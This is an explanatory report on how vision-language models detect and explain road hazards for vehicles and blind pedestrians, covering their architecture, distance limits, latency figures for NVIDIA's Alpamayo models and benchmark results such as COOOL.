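# Hazard recognition by vision-language models in driving and mobility assistance

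## What does it take for a vision-language model to recognise a hazard?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text, so it can answer a question like "Is anything here dangerous?" about a photograph of a street. Vehicle companies and researchers are trying these models to detect and explain dangers on the road and inside the car, and developers of phone and smart-glasses assistants are trying them for blind and low-vision pedestrians. In both settings, a hazard is anything in the scene that could lead to harm unless the driver or pedestrian responds.

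Most published tests use small open models with a few billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), partly because the computers in automated vehicles cannot run large ones. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025) covers only small models for this reason. Each score applies to one model at one date, so it does not set an upper limit on how well the strongest models of late 2026 can perform.

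### From pixels to a sentence

Vo's textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) divides vision-language models into a visual encoder, a language model and a part that connects the two. The encoder cuts the image into small squares called patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. It then adjusts each vector based on all the others, so a patch of dark leather between two bus wheels gets a different vector from the same leather in a shop window. The connecting part, usually a small network, converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. According to *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), the language model then processes the converted patches alongside the question, exactly as if they were pieces of text.

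The answer comes out one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position the language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text so far and repeats. Vo writes the probability of a whole answer t₁ … tₙ, given the image vectors v, as a product:

p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = p(t₁ | v) × p(t₂ | t₁, v) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, v)

Under this formula, each extra word takes more time to generate. Each word also depends on both the image and the text already written, so a fluent answer can depend very little on the image.

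Small objects lose detail in the image encoder, before the language model processes the image. *ResVision* (2026) describes how the encoder of Qwen3.8, a recent open model, merges each two-by-two block of patches into one visual token that covers 32 by 32 pixels. A frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels becomes roughly 2,000 tokens. *COOOL* (AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024), a collection of dashcam videos of unusual hazards, contains more than 10,000 annotations of objects smaller than 50 by 50 pixels, each with an area of at most about two and a half tokens. Many tests also shrink the image first. *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) resized its driving frames to 480 pixels on the longest edge. At that scale, an object 50 pixels wide in a 1,920-pixel frame becomes narrower than a single 16-pixel patch.

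### Broad knowledge, but no measured distance

Developers train these models on millions or billions of image-text pairs from the web. People photograph and caption floods, street parades, escaped horses and overturned lorries, so the model learns to connect such sights with words, and the words with what usually happens next. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a post by the driverless taxi operator Waymo, gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. If the lane past it is clear, a system that checks only for free space could drive through. A vision-language model can contribute a signal to turn round or take another route.

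Captions rarely give distances in metres, though. The Qwen Team and Huazhong University of Science and Technology point out in *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) that training on text questions and answers does not directly constrain depth or 3D layout, so a model can describe a scene fluently and still be imprecise about where things are. Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Prior, Vision as Calibration*, also call metric depth from a single camera ill-posed, because the image does not fix the overall scale. An object H metres tall at a distance of Z metres is h = f × H / Z pixels tall in the image, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, an adult of 1.7 metres at 34 metres and a child of 1.1 metres at 22 metres are both 50 pixels tall. Estimating their distances from the image alone requires knowing f and recognising that one of them is a child.

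Grange and Glantz (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Measuring*, measured this weakness in judging distance, though indoors. They asked Qwen3.5-4B, a model of about 4 billion parameters, for distances between objects in scans of rooms. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and gives credit for each of ten error tolerances, from 50 per cent down to 5 per cent, that an answer meets. The model scored 0.46 with the images and 0.29 without them, so it could get more than half of its score without seeing the room. When the same model could call separate tools for 3D detection and geometry, it scored 0.74. Part of that gain may come from how they chose the frames, which relied on the true positions of the objects.

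The lack of distance information therefore comes from the usual training and design, and engineers can add what is missing. *Unlocking Dense Metric Depth Estimation in VLMs* (2026) attaches a depth-predicting component to a vision-language model and rescales all images to one focal length, so that focal length is no longer unknown. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* also adds a 3D component, but training it with the rest of the model frozen gave limited results. The ordinary pretrained model did not hold 3D structure in a form that was easy to extract.

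### Six steps and one stopped bus

To recognise a hazard, a model must see an object, locate it, judge that it matters, predict what it may do, report this clearly, and do all of this in time. For example, a car approaches a bus stopped at the kerb, and a pair of feet is visible beneath the bus. Someone is on the far side and may come round the front into the car's lane.

The model can see the feet only if the encoder represents them as distinct from shadow and tyre. If it does not, the model answers, "A bus has stopped at the kerb; the lane is clear." The model can also give this answer when the encoder's vectors do contain the feet but the language model fails to use them. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) calls the first a perceptual failure and the second a cognitive failure. Both have the same effect on the road, but they need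 different fixes, and a sharper image helps only with perceptual failure. The paper also found that even an object's presence becomes harder to read from a small model's internal vectors as the object gets farther away.

Sometimes cameras cannot see a hazard. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told the podcast Cheeky Pint about a car in San Francisco that was edging round a stopped bus when it detected a pedestrian behind the bus, slowed and gave more room. The pedestrian then walked out. The cameras could not see the pedestrian, but engineers found that lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, had picked up faint reflections of moving feet under the bus. A model using only camera images would have had to infer the danger from the presence of the bus.

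To locate the feet, a model must get their side, their distance and their relation to the car's path right. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* reports that small models have particular difficulty telling left from right, which is the simplest part of this task. A model that makes a mistake in locating the feet might place them at the rear of the bus when they are at the front, or at 25 metres when they are at 15, a difference that a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers in 0.7 seconds.

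The model must then judge whether what it sees is a hazard. Feet are visible beneath many stopped buses, and most belong to people waiting on the pavement. Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vision and Language* that many of the most consequential driving decisions depend more on interpreting the context than on detecting a particular object. A model can fail by accurately listing what it sees without ranking it by importance (a bus, two parked cars, a shop sign, some feet), or by warning about every bus.

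Foreseeing a hazard means judging what could happen in the next few seconds. If a model writes "The pedestrian is behind the bus and not in the lane, so continue", it may be right about where the pedestrian is, but the advice is dangerous because the pedestrian could step out. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) proposes using a vision-language model to foresee such hazards. Given an image of a bus at a crosswalk, the model would output a high probability of a hidden pedestrian, and a conventional planner would choose the car's path accordingly. This is a suggestion for deployment, and the example is not a test result. Liu and colleagues measured how much time foresight could gain. In 523 driving clips, experts marked when a cue first appeared and when the danger itself came into view. The median gap was 1.63 seconds, or about 23 metres at 50 kilometres per hour. The study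 kept only clips with a usable cue, so the figure describes hazards that give a warning and doesn't show how many do.

An answer can meet all of these requirements and still be badly worded. "Exercise caution, as there may be activity near the bus" gives a driver little to act on; "Someone behind the bus may step out in front of it: slow down" is better. Software needs even plainer wording. Liu and colleagues deducted a point whenever a command meant for an automated vehicle contained a condition, because "brake if somebody appears" leaves the vehicle to decide whether to brake.

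A hazard warning is useful only if it arrives in time to act on. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 14 metres every second, so a model that describes the weather and the buildings before the hazard can give a correct warning about a bus that the car has already passed. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes vision-language models as good at high-level reasoning but too slow for real-time control.

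Recognising a hazard requires all six steps to succeed, so their success rates multiply. If each step succeeds 95% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, all six succeed about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). A high score on naming objects in pictures measures only one of the six steps.

### Visible, latent and out-of-label hazards

A visible hazard is already in view, such as a cyclist swerving into the lane or a hole in the pavement. A latent hazard has not yet appeared, but something in the scene suggests it, as the feet suggest a person about to cross. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old who was crossing mid-block in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian*, a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US accident investigator. Waymo states in *A Commitment to Transparency and Road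 Safety* (2026) that the child came out from behind a tall SUV, and that the car detected the child at once and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Immediate detection was not early enough to avoid the collision. The earlier cues were a tall stopped vehicle and an elementary school at half past eight in the morning, and recognising a hazard from them takes foresight.

An out-of-label hazard is a dangerous object outside the categories a detector learned in training. The examples AlShami and colleagues collected include kangaroos, wild boars, plastic bags and smoke. A hazard can be both out-of-label and latent, because the first depends on the detector's categories and the second on what the camera can see. For example, a mattress might lie beyond the brow of a hill, with brake lights coming on in front of it.

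Much of the interest in vision-language models comes from this category. As Greer and colleagues describe it, conventional driving perception recognises predefined classes of object and struggles with novelty and ambiguity. Roads and pavements often contain objects outside these classes, such as a ladder in the middle lane or an electric scooter lying across a dropped kerb. A model trained on captions has words for all of these, and its developers hope that it can also recognise them as dangerous without labelled examples. However, the Qwen Team warns that extensive further training on driving data can make a model lose the general knowledge it was chosen for.

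### Recall and false-alarm rate

Recall is the share of real hazards that a system reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless scenes that it reports as hazardous. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can be high even when one of these rates is poor. In *BD-HazardVLM*, Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues (2026) assembled 500 road images from Bangladesh, 445 with a major hazard and 55 without. The table compares two imaginary systems on that mix.

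| System | Hazards reported | Hazards missed | False alarms | Correct all-clears | Recall | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "hazard" | 445 | 0 | 55 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Discriminates fairly well | 400 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 90% | 9% | 90% |

The three small open models that Al Maruf and colleagues tested scored between 88.0 and 89.2 per cent on the yes-or-no question of whether a hazard was present. We can learn almost nothing about the models from these scores alone, because a system that always answers "hazard" is useless, yet its accuracy is only one point from that of a system that might be worth having.

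The mix of images matters in the other direction too, because a false-alarm rate that looks modest in a test can be unbearable in everyday travel. Al Maruf and colleagues chose their images for variety and difficulty, while most moments of most journeys are harmless. If the better system from the table were shown 10,000 ordinary scenes containing ten hazards, it would report nine of the ten, along with about 900 harmless scenes, so roughly one alarm in a hundred would be real.

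### Drivers, vehicles and blind pedestrians

These answers could serve drivers and automated vehicles, or blind and low-vision pedestrians with a phone or camera glasses. The two groups need different information about the same bus. A driver needs to know that the feet visible beneath it may belong to someone about to cross. A blind passenger waiting on the pavement is more likely to need the position of the door, or a warning that a cyclist is coming between the bus stop and the kerb.

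The most obvious difference between driving and walking is speed. In the two seconds a model might take to answer, a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 28 metres, while a person walking at 1.4 metres per second travels less than three. The delay can still endanger someone who uses a long cane, because the cane reaches only about a metre ahead and they could walk into an open cellar hatch before the warning arrives.

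The sensors also differ. Waymo's cars combine cameras with lidar, which supplies the 3D geometry, and radar, which tracks speed and works through heavy rain and fog. A vision-language model in such a car can rely on these other sensors for distance. A phone or a pair of glasses usually has a camera and, at best, a short-range depth sensor, and its view swings with the user's hand or head. The model may then be the only source of distance estimates, the task its training helps with least.

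Whether anyone catches a model's mistake depends on who can check its answer. A sighted driver can look at the road. An automated car can compare the model's output with its other sensors, and Waymo adds an independent layer that tests every planned path against physical limits and traffic law. A blind pedestrian who hears "the path ahead is clear" can check with a cane, by listening, or by asking someone nearby. A cane will detect a kerb but not a branch at head height. A bicycle is harder to hear than a diesel engine, and a spoken description interferes with listening.

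## How are vision-language models built into vehicles, and are they fast enough?

Engineers connect vision-language models to vehicles in four ways. The more directly a model's answer affects steering and braking, the less time the model has to produce it, from days down to about a tenth of a second. In the table, "planner" means the software that chooses a car's path and speed.

| Arrangement | Data flow | Who or what acts on the answer |
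|---|---|---|
| Offline labelling and search | Recorded video → model → text labels → training data or searchable archive | Engineers and training software, after the drive |
| Driver warning | Live camera → model → alert | The human driver |
| Slow adviser | Live camera → model → advice → planner, which also receives live sensor data → path | The planner |
| Vision-language-action model | Live cameras and recent motion → model → written reason → path | The controllers for steering and speed |

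### Labelling and searching recorded drives

Test cars record far more video than people can watch. A vision-language model can process it afterwards in a data centre and describe what the car did in each clip and why. Engineers can then search the text for rare scenes, such as a pedestrian coming out from behind a bus, and use the clips to train the models that run in the car. Delay hardly matters here. At ten seconds per clip, one computer would need 81 days to process 700,000 clips, but the work could be split among 81 computers and finished in a day.

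*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes NVIDIA's driving model, which was trained on video clips. NVIDIA combined automatic and human labelling to attach a short explanation to each clip. The hard part was avoiding hindsight. A labeller who watches a whole clip can explain the car's braking by a pedestrian who appears only later, and a model trained on that label learns to cite things it cannot yet see. NVIDIA's procedure therefore marks the moment of decision and accepts only evidence from before it. If feet are visible beneath a bus, for example, a good label cites the bus and the feet but not the person who steps out two seconds later.

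The procedure also excludes vague advice to "be cautious". Each label must name at least one decision from a fixed list, with at most one about speed (such as yielding) and at most one about steering (such as moving over within the lane). NVIDIA still warns that automatic labels can misidentify causes and that a model may learn the quirks of the labelling. A labelling mistake puts nobody in immediate danger, but it can affect every car that runs a model trained on those labels.

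### Alerting a human driver

A warning function adds an alert and leaves the driving to a person or to an existing driver-assistance system. Sony first showed one on 5 November 2026 at the China International Import Expo. A news report, IT之家's *索尼全球首发“基于视觉语言模型的驾驶接管危险预警”，为驾驶员提供分级提示* (2026), describes how it works. A vision-language model analyses images of the road ahead and judges whether conditions are close to or beyond the assistance system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend it to work. The driver then gets one of three alerts:

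- Near the boundary, the alert tells the driver to prepare to take over.
- Beyond the boundary, but with no urgent danger, it prompts the driver to take over.
- In a high-risk situation, such as a sudden obstacle or a failure of the car's perception, it calls for an emergency takeover.

Steadily worsening rain might trigger the lowest alert level and a mattress in the lane the highest. A language model suits the lowest level best, because rain gets heavier over minutes and a one-second delay does no harm. An emergency alert must come early enough to allow for the model's delay and for the time the driver needs to look up, work out what is wrong and act. At 120 kilometres per hour, the car travels 33 metres in each second of that time. The language model may also fail along with the driving system if both rely on the same camera, for example when low sun dazzles it.

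Sony's team trained and checked the model on data from a digital twin, a simulated copy of a real environment, with scenes in daylight, at night, in heavy rain and at high speed. Sony is now testing it on real roads in the Xiangcheng district of Suzhou with Tsinghua University's school of automotive engineering. The system is meant for carmakers and suppliers of driving systems, who have to decide when and how to ask the driver to take over. IT之家 gives no recall, false-alarm rate or delay for the system, so it is still unclear how useful it is. Darkness and heavy rain are easy to simulate, but sudden obstacles are harder to cover because they can be almost anything and a simulator contains only those that somebody put into it.

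### A slow adviser beside a fast planner

A planner must update its choice of path many times a second, which is too often for a model that writes sentences. Some systems therefore separate a slow vision-language reasoner from a fast planner. The language model examines the scene at intervals and passes its conclusion to the planner, which keeps working with fresh sensor data. DriveVLM (Tian, Gu and colleagues, 2024) is an early example, and *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) places it in this group.

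When the model warns about a stopped bus, the planner slows the car. If a person then appears, the fast part of the system detects them and brakes without waiting for the model's next output. The model's advice is always slightly out of date, but this does little harm when the condition lasts, as with a closed lane, a burning vehicle or a school zone. Advice about a cyclist who has just swerved would arrive too late to help.

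It is difficult to decide how much weight the planner should give the language model's advice. A planner that always follows the advice will brake for every false alarm, but one that gives it little weight can override a correct warning about a hidden pedestrian because its own sensors show an empty lane. Detecting hidden pedestrians is one of the main reasons for adding the language model.

Waymo's driverless taxis use a division of this kind. Waymo describes a fast component that combines camera, lidar and radar data over time, and a "Driving VLM" that handles complex and rare situations. Waymo trained this model using Google's Gemini and then further trained it on its own driving data. Waymo (2026) leaves real-time control to the fast component, but the language model may still be able to affect how the car moves. In 2026 conference slides, Waymo shows both components together with a shared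 decoder, whose outputs include driving actions and predictions of what other road users will do. In that design, the language model contributes to the path without steering the car itself, and it can do so through vectors as well as text. Waymo also reports in the slides more than 170 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025, but that figure reflects the whole system, including the lidar, the radar and the independent checks on each path, so it does not show how much the language model adds.

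Waymo has also experimented with using a language model for the whole driving task. Its research model EMMA (Waymo, 2024), which is powered by Gemini, generates the car's future path directly from sensor data.

### A model that writes a reason and then a path

A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model extended to output a driving path or control commands as well as text. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 is a well-documented example. It generates a written reason first and a path second, so the probability of its whole output is a product of two terms:

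p(reason, path | images, motion) = p(reason | images, motion) × p(path | images, motion, reason)

The path can therefore depend on the reason, but the formula does not guarantee that it does. A later section examines whether it does in practice.

NVIDIA's recording cars have seven cameras, but the main experiments used two that face forward, one with a 120-degree view and one with a 30-degree telephoto view. The encoder divides each image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and halves the resolution, so each visual token covers 28 by 28 pixels and an image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens. With six to ten cameras, this method would produce thousands of tokens at every time step, too many for real-time use. NVIDIA therefore also tested encoders that compress several cameras together. One needs only eight tokens per image, and the model's paths were about as accurate as with the standard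 encoder.

Average path accuracy, however, is a poor measure of how well a model detects small hazards. If both cameras behave like ideal pinhole cameras and produce images 448 pixels wide, the 1.1-metre child from the first section, standing 22 metres away, is about 6 pixels (a quarter of a token) tall in the wide view and 42 pixels (one and a half tokens) tall in the telephoto view.

The visual tokens go to Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA trained further on 3.7 million questions and answers about the physical world. The model also receives the car's recent motion and, if available, a navigation instruction. It then writes a short explanation, one token at a time. At a construction site, for example, it wrote that the car was "nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers".

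**Generating the path.** A separate component, the path decoder, produces the path by diffusion, which means that it starts from random numbers and corrects them in steps until they form a plausible result. The numbers are 64 pairs, one for each tenth of a second of the next 6.4 seconds. Each pair holds an acceleration a and a curvature κ, which measures how sharply the car turns. At each correction, the decoder estimates a direction u from the images, the motion, the reason and the current numbers, and takes a step of size δ:

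new numbers = old numbers + δ × u

With δ = 0.2, five corrections complete the path. Standard equations of motion then turn the pairs into speeds v and headings θ, where Δt is 0.1 seconds:

vᵢ₊₁ = vᵢ + aᵢ Δt

θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ + κᵢ (vᵢ Δt + ½ aᵢ Δt²)

The bracket in the second equation is the distance covered in one step, so the heading changes by curvature times distance. A car at 13.9 metres per second (50 kilometres per hour) that brakes at 5 metres per second squared loses 0.5 metres per second in each step. The decoder sets accelerations and curvatures, so the path cannot jump sideways, as it could if the decoder set each position freely. The diffusion decoder took 8.75 milliseconds, compared with 222 milliseconds when NVIDIA had the language model write out the path as 127 tokens instead.

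### How much the written reason improves the driving

NVIDIA compared Alpamayo-R1 with a version of the same model that produces a path without a reason. One measure was average displacement error, the mean distance between the model's path and the human driver's at matching moments. Each model proposed six paths, and NVIDIA scored only the one closest to the human driver's. On difficult scenes, the error over six seconds fell from 0.994 to 0.868 metres with reasons, which NVIDIA reports as a 12 per cent improvement. On ordinary scenes, it fell from 0.834 to 0.794 metres. All the models had half a billion parameters, which is small even for this field.

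Scoring only the best of six predicted paths makes a model look more accurate than it would be in a car, which must commit to one path before anyone knows which is best. Li and colleagues scored Alpamayo 1, NVIDIA's publicly released model, both ways. Over 6.4 seconds, the best of six paths was off by an average of 0.80 metres, and a single path by 1.87 metres.

NVIDIA also let the models drive in a simulator built from recorded drives, in 75 difficult scenes of 20 seconds each. The version that writes reasons left the road in 11 per cent of scenes (±2 points), compared with 17 per cent (±3) for the version without reasons. That looks like a real improvement. The reported 25 per cent cut in close encounters with other road users is much weaker evidence, because the rate fell only from 4 per cent (±3 points) to 3 per cent (±2), a difference of about one scene. When NVIDIA counted only the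 events for which the car was responsible, the distance driven between events was almost the same for both versions, at 0.86 and 0.87 kilometres. The simulated pedestrians and vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react to the car.

Further training helped more with close encounters. NVIDIA rewarded the model for sound reasoning, for paths that match that reasoning, and for safe paths. In a separate evaluation, the close-encounter rate fell from 6.9 to 3.7 per cent. Most of that drop came when the company added the safety reward.

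NVIDIA then put the model in a test car, which drove through city traffic without human intervention. In the paper's example, the car stopped at a red light at an intersection, waited, and turned when the light went green. The paper doesn't report how far the car drove, so the test shows that the system can run in a car but not how often it would fail.

### From 99 milliseconds to 704

NVIDIA timed Alpamayo-R1 at 99 milliseconds from images to path on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a workstation graphics card. That is just under the 100 milliseconds the company treats as the usual real-time requirement. Writing a 40-token reason took 70 of the 99 milliseconds, and the version that wrote no reason took 29.

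Li and colleagues timed the released Alpamayo 1 at 704 milliseconds and its successor, the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5, at 717. They then used a set of techniques called FlashDrive to cut these times to 155 and 151 milliseconds, respectively. The table compares the stages in milliseconds, and its figures for the released code are for Alpamayo 1.5.

| Stage | Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA's timing | Alpamayo 1.5 as released | Alpamayo 1.5 with FlashDrive |
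|---|---|---|---|
| Encode the images | 3.4 | 87.0 | 12.0 |
| Process images and text in the language model | 16.5 | 165.3 | 47.2 |
| Write the reason | 70 | 271.7 | 45.3 |
| Generate the path | 8.8 | 192.9 | 46.9 |
| Total | 99 | 717 | 151 |

Neither hardware nor the number of paths explains the gap. Li and colleagues used a card from the same family, and 704 milliseconds is the time for a single path.

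The released Alpamayo 1 model generally does more computation per decision than the versions in NVIDIA's paper. In *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that its code uses 16 images per decision, four moments from each of four cameras, while NVIDIA's paper reports most of its results with two cameras. The code also makes ten corrections to the path by default, compared with five in NVIDIA's timing and eight in Li and colleagues' runs.

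The released code also wastes time by sending the graphics card hundreds of small jobs one after another, which leaves the card idle between them. Li and colleagues recorded the whole sequence of jobs, replayed it in one go, and merged some of the jobs. This cut the delay of Alpamayo 1.5 from 717 to 513 milliseconds without changing what the model computes.

Model size may account for much of the remaining speed gap. NVIDIA's paper covers versions from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, but its timing table does not give the size of the model it timed. That model generated 40 tokens in 70 milliseconds, or 571 tokens per second. The released Alpamayo 1.5 generates 56 per second, or 327 with every FlashDrive technique applied. A smaller model in NVIDIA's test would explain the difference, but more heavily optimised software could also explain it.

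Most of FlashDrive's remaining savings come from reducing work that the model repeats or can predict. Three of every four frames were already used for the previous decision, so FlashDrive encodes only the newest one and reuses stored results for the others. The model's stated reasons for its driving decisions are short and formulaic, so a small helper model predicts several tokens at once and the main model checks them, accepting 5.6 on average. In the diffusion stage, the direction u barely changes during the middle steps, so FlashDrive reuses it for four of the eight steps. It also stores the language model's parameters with fewer bits.

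FlashDrive did little harm to accuracy. For Alpamayo 1, the error of a single path improved from 1.87 to 1.66 metres, while the best-of-six error worsened from 0.80 to 0.91 metres. In simulation, Alpamayo 1.5 had a collision rate of 0.15 with FlashDrive and 0.19 without it, and an off-road rate of 0.32 compared with 0.41. These rates are high for a system that controls a car, even allowing for the simulator's imperfect images.

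Generating several paths for a planner to choose from, which Li and colleagues describe as typical in real driving, can add delay. Alpamayo 1.5 took 2,610 milliseconds to generate six paths because its released design writes a separate reason for each. FlashDrive reduced this to 246 milliseconds. Jeon and colleagues used a simpler method in which all the paths share one reason. The paths stayed about as varied and accurate, and together with more efficient path generation, this cut the delay by up to 69 per cent.

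All these times come from a powerful workstation card. On the Jetson Thor, a compact computer for robots and other machines, Alpamayo 1.5 took 3,770 milliseconds for one path, and 944 milliseconds with FlashDrive. A carmaker that wants to run a model of this size therefore has to pay for a large computer, accept a long delay or shrink the model.

### What the delay costs at 50 kilometres per hour

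The distance a car travels before it can respond is its speed multiplied by the delay. The table adds an example in which a child steps out 20 metres ahead. The example assumes that the car can respond only through the model, the brakes act at once, and the car slows at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road. Once it starts braking, the car needs 13.8 metres to stop.

| Delay | System | Distance before braking | Speed on reaching the child |
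|---|---|---|---|
| 99 ms | Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA's timing | 1.4 m | Stops in time |
| 155 ms | Alpamayo 1 with FlashDrive | 2.2 m | Stops in time |
| 704 ms | Alpamayo 1 as released | 9.8 m | 25 km/h |
| 0.8 s | ReCogDrive in a test van, described below | 11.1 m | 30 km/h |
| 2,610 ms | Alpamayo 1.5 as released, six paths | 36.3 m | 50 km/h |

The delay can be up to twice as long if the model starts each decision only after finishing the last one. A child who appears just after the model has taken in its images cannot be detected until the next decision. At 704 milliseconds per decision, the worst-case delay is 1.4 seconds, in which the car travels 19.6 metres, almost the entire distance to the child.

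Anticipating hazards gives the model more time, but only a limited amount. Liu and colleagues found a median warning of 1.63 seconds. A model that needs 704 milliseconds leaves about 0.9 seconds of that, or about 0.2 seconds in the worst case. A model that needs 99 milliseconds leaves at least 1.4 seconds.

### A dummy behind a parked vehicle

In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested a slow model on this kind of hazard. In an empty car park, they used a rope to pull a child-sized dummy on a wheeled board from behind a parked vehicle into the path of a Ford E-Transit van. The van ran ReCogDrive, which combines a vision-language model of about 2 billion parameters with a diffusion planner and uses one front camera. Each decision took about 0.8 seconds.

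Before the track test, they retrained the planner in simulation. They rebuilt real street scenes in 3D, added a parked vehicle and a pedestrian who emerges from behind it, and trained the planner to copy a rule-based driver that slows down before reaching the parked vehicle. After each of five rounds, they measured where the model still failed and generated more scenes of that kind. They also included an identical version of every scene without the pedestrian, to teach the model not to brake unnecessarily. On simulated test scenes, the share of predicted paths that avoided the pedestrian rose from 39.0 to 76.5 per cent.

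They ran two kinds of test with the van. In the first, the rule-based driver controlled the van, and they later gave each version of the model the recorded images and asked what path it would have chosen. The share of collision-free paths rose from 78.1 per cent before retraining to 98.9 per cent after it, though the van never followed these paths. In the second, the model controlled the van's speed, with a safety driver ready to brake. The original model got past the dummy without an intervention in one of five trials, and the retrained model did so in four of five. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this favourable to retraining would still occur about one time in ten, so the trials support the recorded results but are not conclusive.

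The retrained van did better mainly because it was already going slower when the dummy appeared. Its median speed was then 2.87 metres per second, compared with 3.98 before retraining, which left 3.6 seconds before the point of conflict instead of 1.9. It also slowed more after the dummy appeared, but neither version brought the van to a full stop. On the recorded images, the model's response to the dummy was no better after retraining. Retraining can teach a model to be careful near a parked vehicle, but it does not shorten the model's 0.8-second delay. The speeds were low, at 10 to 14 kilometres per hour, so the van covered only 2 to 3 metres during each decision.

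Simulated results can be misleading. Luo and colleagues retrained another version further by letting it drive in the simulator. It passed the hidden pedestrian safely in 86 per cent of simulated drives, but in only two of five trials with the real van. The version that succeeded in four of five real trials had passed safely in 43 per cent of simulated drives.

The twin scenes without a pedestrian were essential to the training. When Luo and colleagues left them out, the collision-free share in simulation rose to 94.4 per cent, but the model had learned to brake indiscriminately. Where no pedestrian appeared, its planned paths covered only 22 per cent of the distance the rule-based driver would have travelled.

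## How well do they find and judge road hazards in tests?

Researchers test hazard recognition mainly with dashcam clips and photographs, and the results depend heavily on the question. When they ask whether a hazardous scene contains anything dangerous, the stronger models almost always answer yes. The models are right much less often about what the danger is, how soon it matters and what the driver should do. On some of these questions, small models score worse than a program that always gives the same answer.

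### Naming the unexpected

AlShami and colleagues' COOOL, a collection of 200 dashcam clips focused on unusual hazards, was also used for a competition. Entrants had to find the moment when the driver first reacted, pick out the hazardous object and name it. The organisers supplied a box round every object in every frame, so entrants did not have to detect the objects themselves. More than 100,000 boxes are round vehicles and 40,000 are round animals. Only about 7 per cent of the boxes are smaller than 50 by 50 pixels, but these matter for early warning because distant hazards look small.

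A name counted as correct if it contained the annotators' label for the object. To discourage long lists of guesses, AlShami and colleagues divided the number of correct answers by the number of real hazards or the number of guesses, whichever was larger. The final score was the average of the three task scores.

Picek, Čermák and Hanzl (2024), in *Zero-shot hazard identification in Autonomous Driving*, describe the entry that came second among 32 teams. They worked zero-shot, meaning they did not train any model on examples of the task. They used Molmo, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, to name the hazards. They cut out the five largest images of each object, asked Molmo for the five most likely labels for each, and kept the five most frequent words. One result was "vehicle bush animal obstacle hazard".

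This method scored 0.162 out of 1 for naming on the private test data, which decided the final ranking. The organisers' simple baseline scored 0.009. When Picek and colleagues asked Molmo for a short sentence instead of labels, with the same model and images, the score fell to 0.069. Part of that drop probably comes from the scoring rule, because a list of nouns is more likely than a sentence to contain the annotators' exact label.

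Molmo, which named the hazards, contributed little to Picek and colleagues' second place. The overall score of 0.518 averages 0.821 for detecting the driver's reaction, 0.570 for picking out the hazard and 0.162 for naming it. The team detected reactions from the motion of the image and the growth of the boxes, and picked out hazards with an ordinary image classifier. With no correct names, the entry would have scored 0.464 and come fourth. For comparison, a program that marks every frame as "the driver has already reacted" scores 0.688 on reaction, above the organisers' baseline of 0.584.

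Exact-word matching also rejects good answers. If the label is "kangaroo", "large marsupial in the lane" scores zero. In *Towards a Multi-Agent Vision-Language System for Zero-Shot Novel Hazardous Object Detection* (2025), Shriram, Perisetla and colleagues therefore had people write a short description of the hazard in each COOOL clip, such as "A cat crossing the road". They called the extended collection COOOLER and scored answers by how similar they were in meaning to these descriptions.

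Their own system combined several models. OmniVLM, a vision-language model with fewer than a billion parameters, described the hazards in 25 frames of a ten-second clip, and GPT-4o-mini ranked them by danger. Separately, a model called VILA listed the objects on the road 20 times. GPT-4o-mini then kept only the hazards that also appeared in VILA's lists and picked out the unusual ones. This cross-check was meant to remove hazards that a model had inferred but that weren't visible in the clip.

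The system's average similarity to the human descriptions was 0.39, where 1 is a perfect match. Shriram and colleagues had set 0.80 as the threshold for success, but they report only the average, not the share of clips that passed. The system produced no answer for several clips, which lowered the average, but they found its descriptions good when it did answer. An average of 0.39 could therefore come from a system that describes most hazards vaguely or from one that describes some well and misses the rest. In one clip, the only "hazard" is a small piece of debris on an exit ramp that the car is passing, so a system that sensibly ignores the debris loses points.

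### What a caption score measures

Shriram and colleagues measured closeness in meaning with cosine similarity. Software turns each description into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors A and B:

similarity = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

Descriptions of the same subject have vectors that point in similar directions and score near 1, while unrelated ones score near 0. "Kangaroo" and "large marsupial" therefore have similar vectors.

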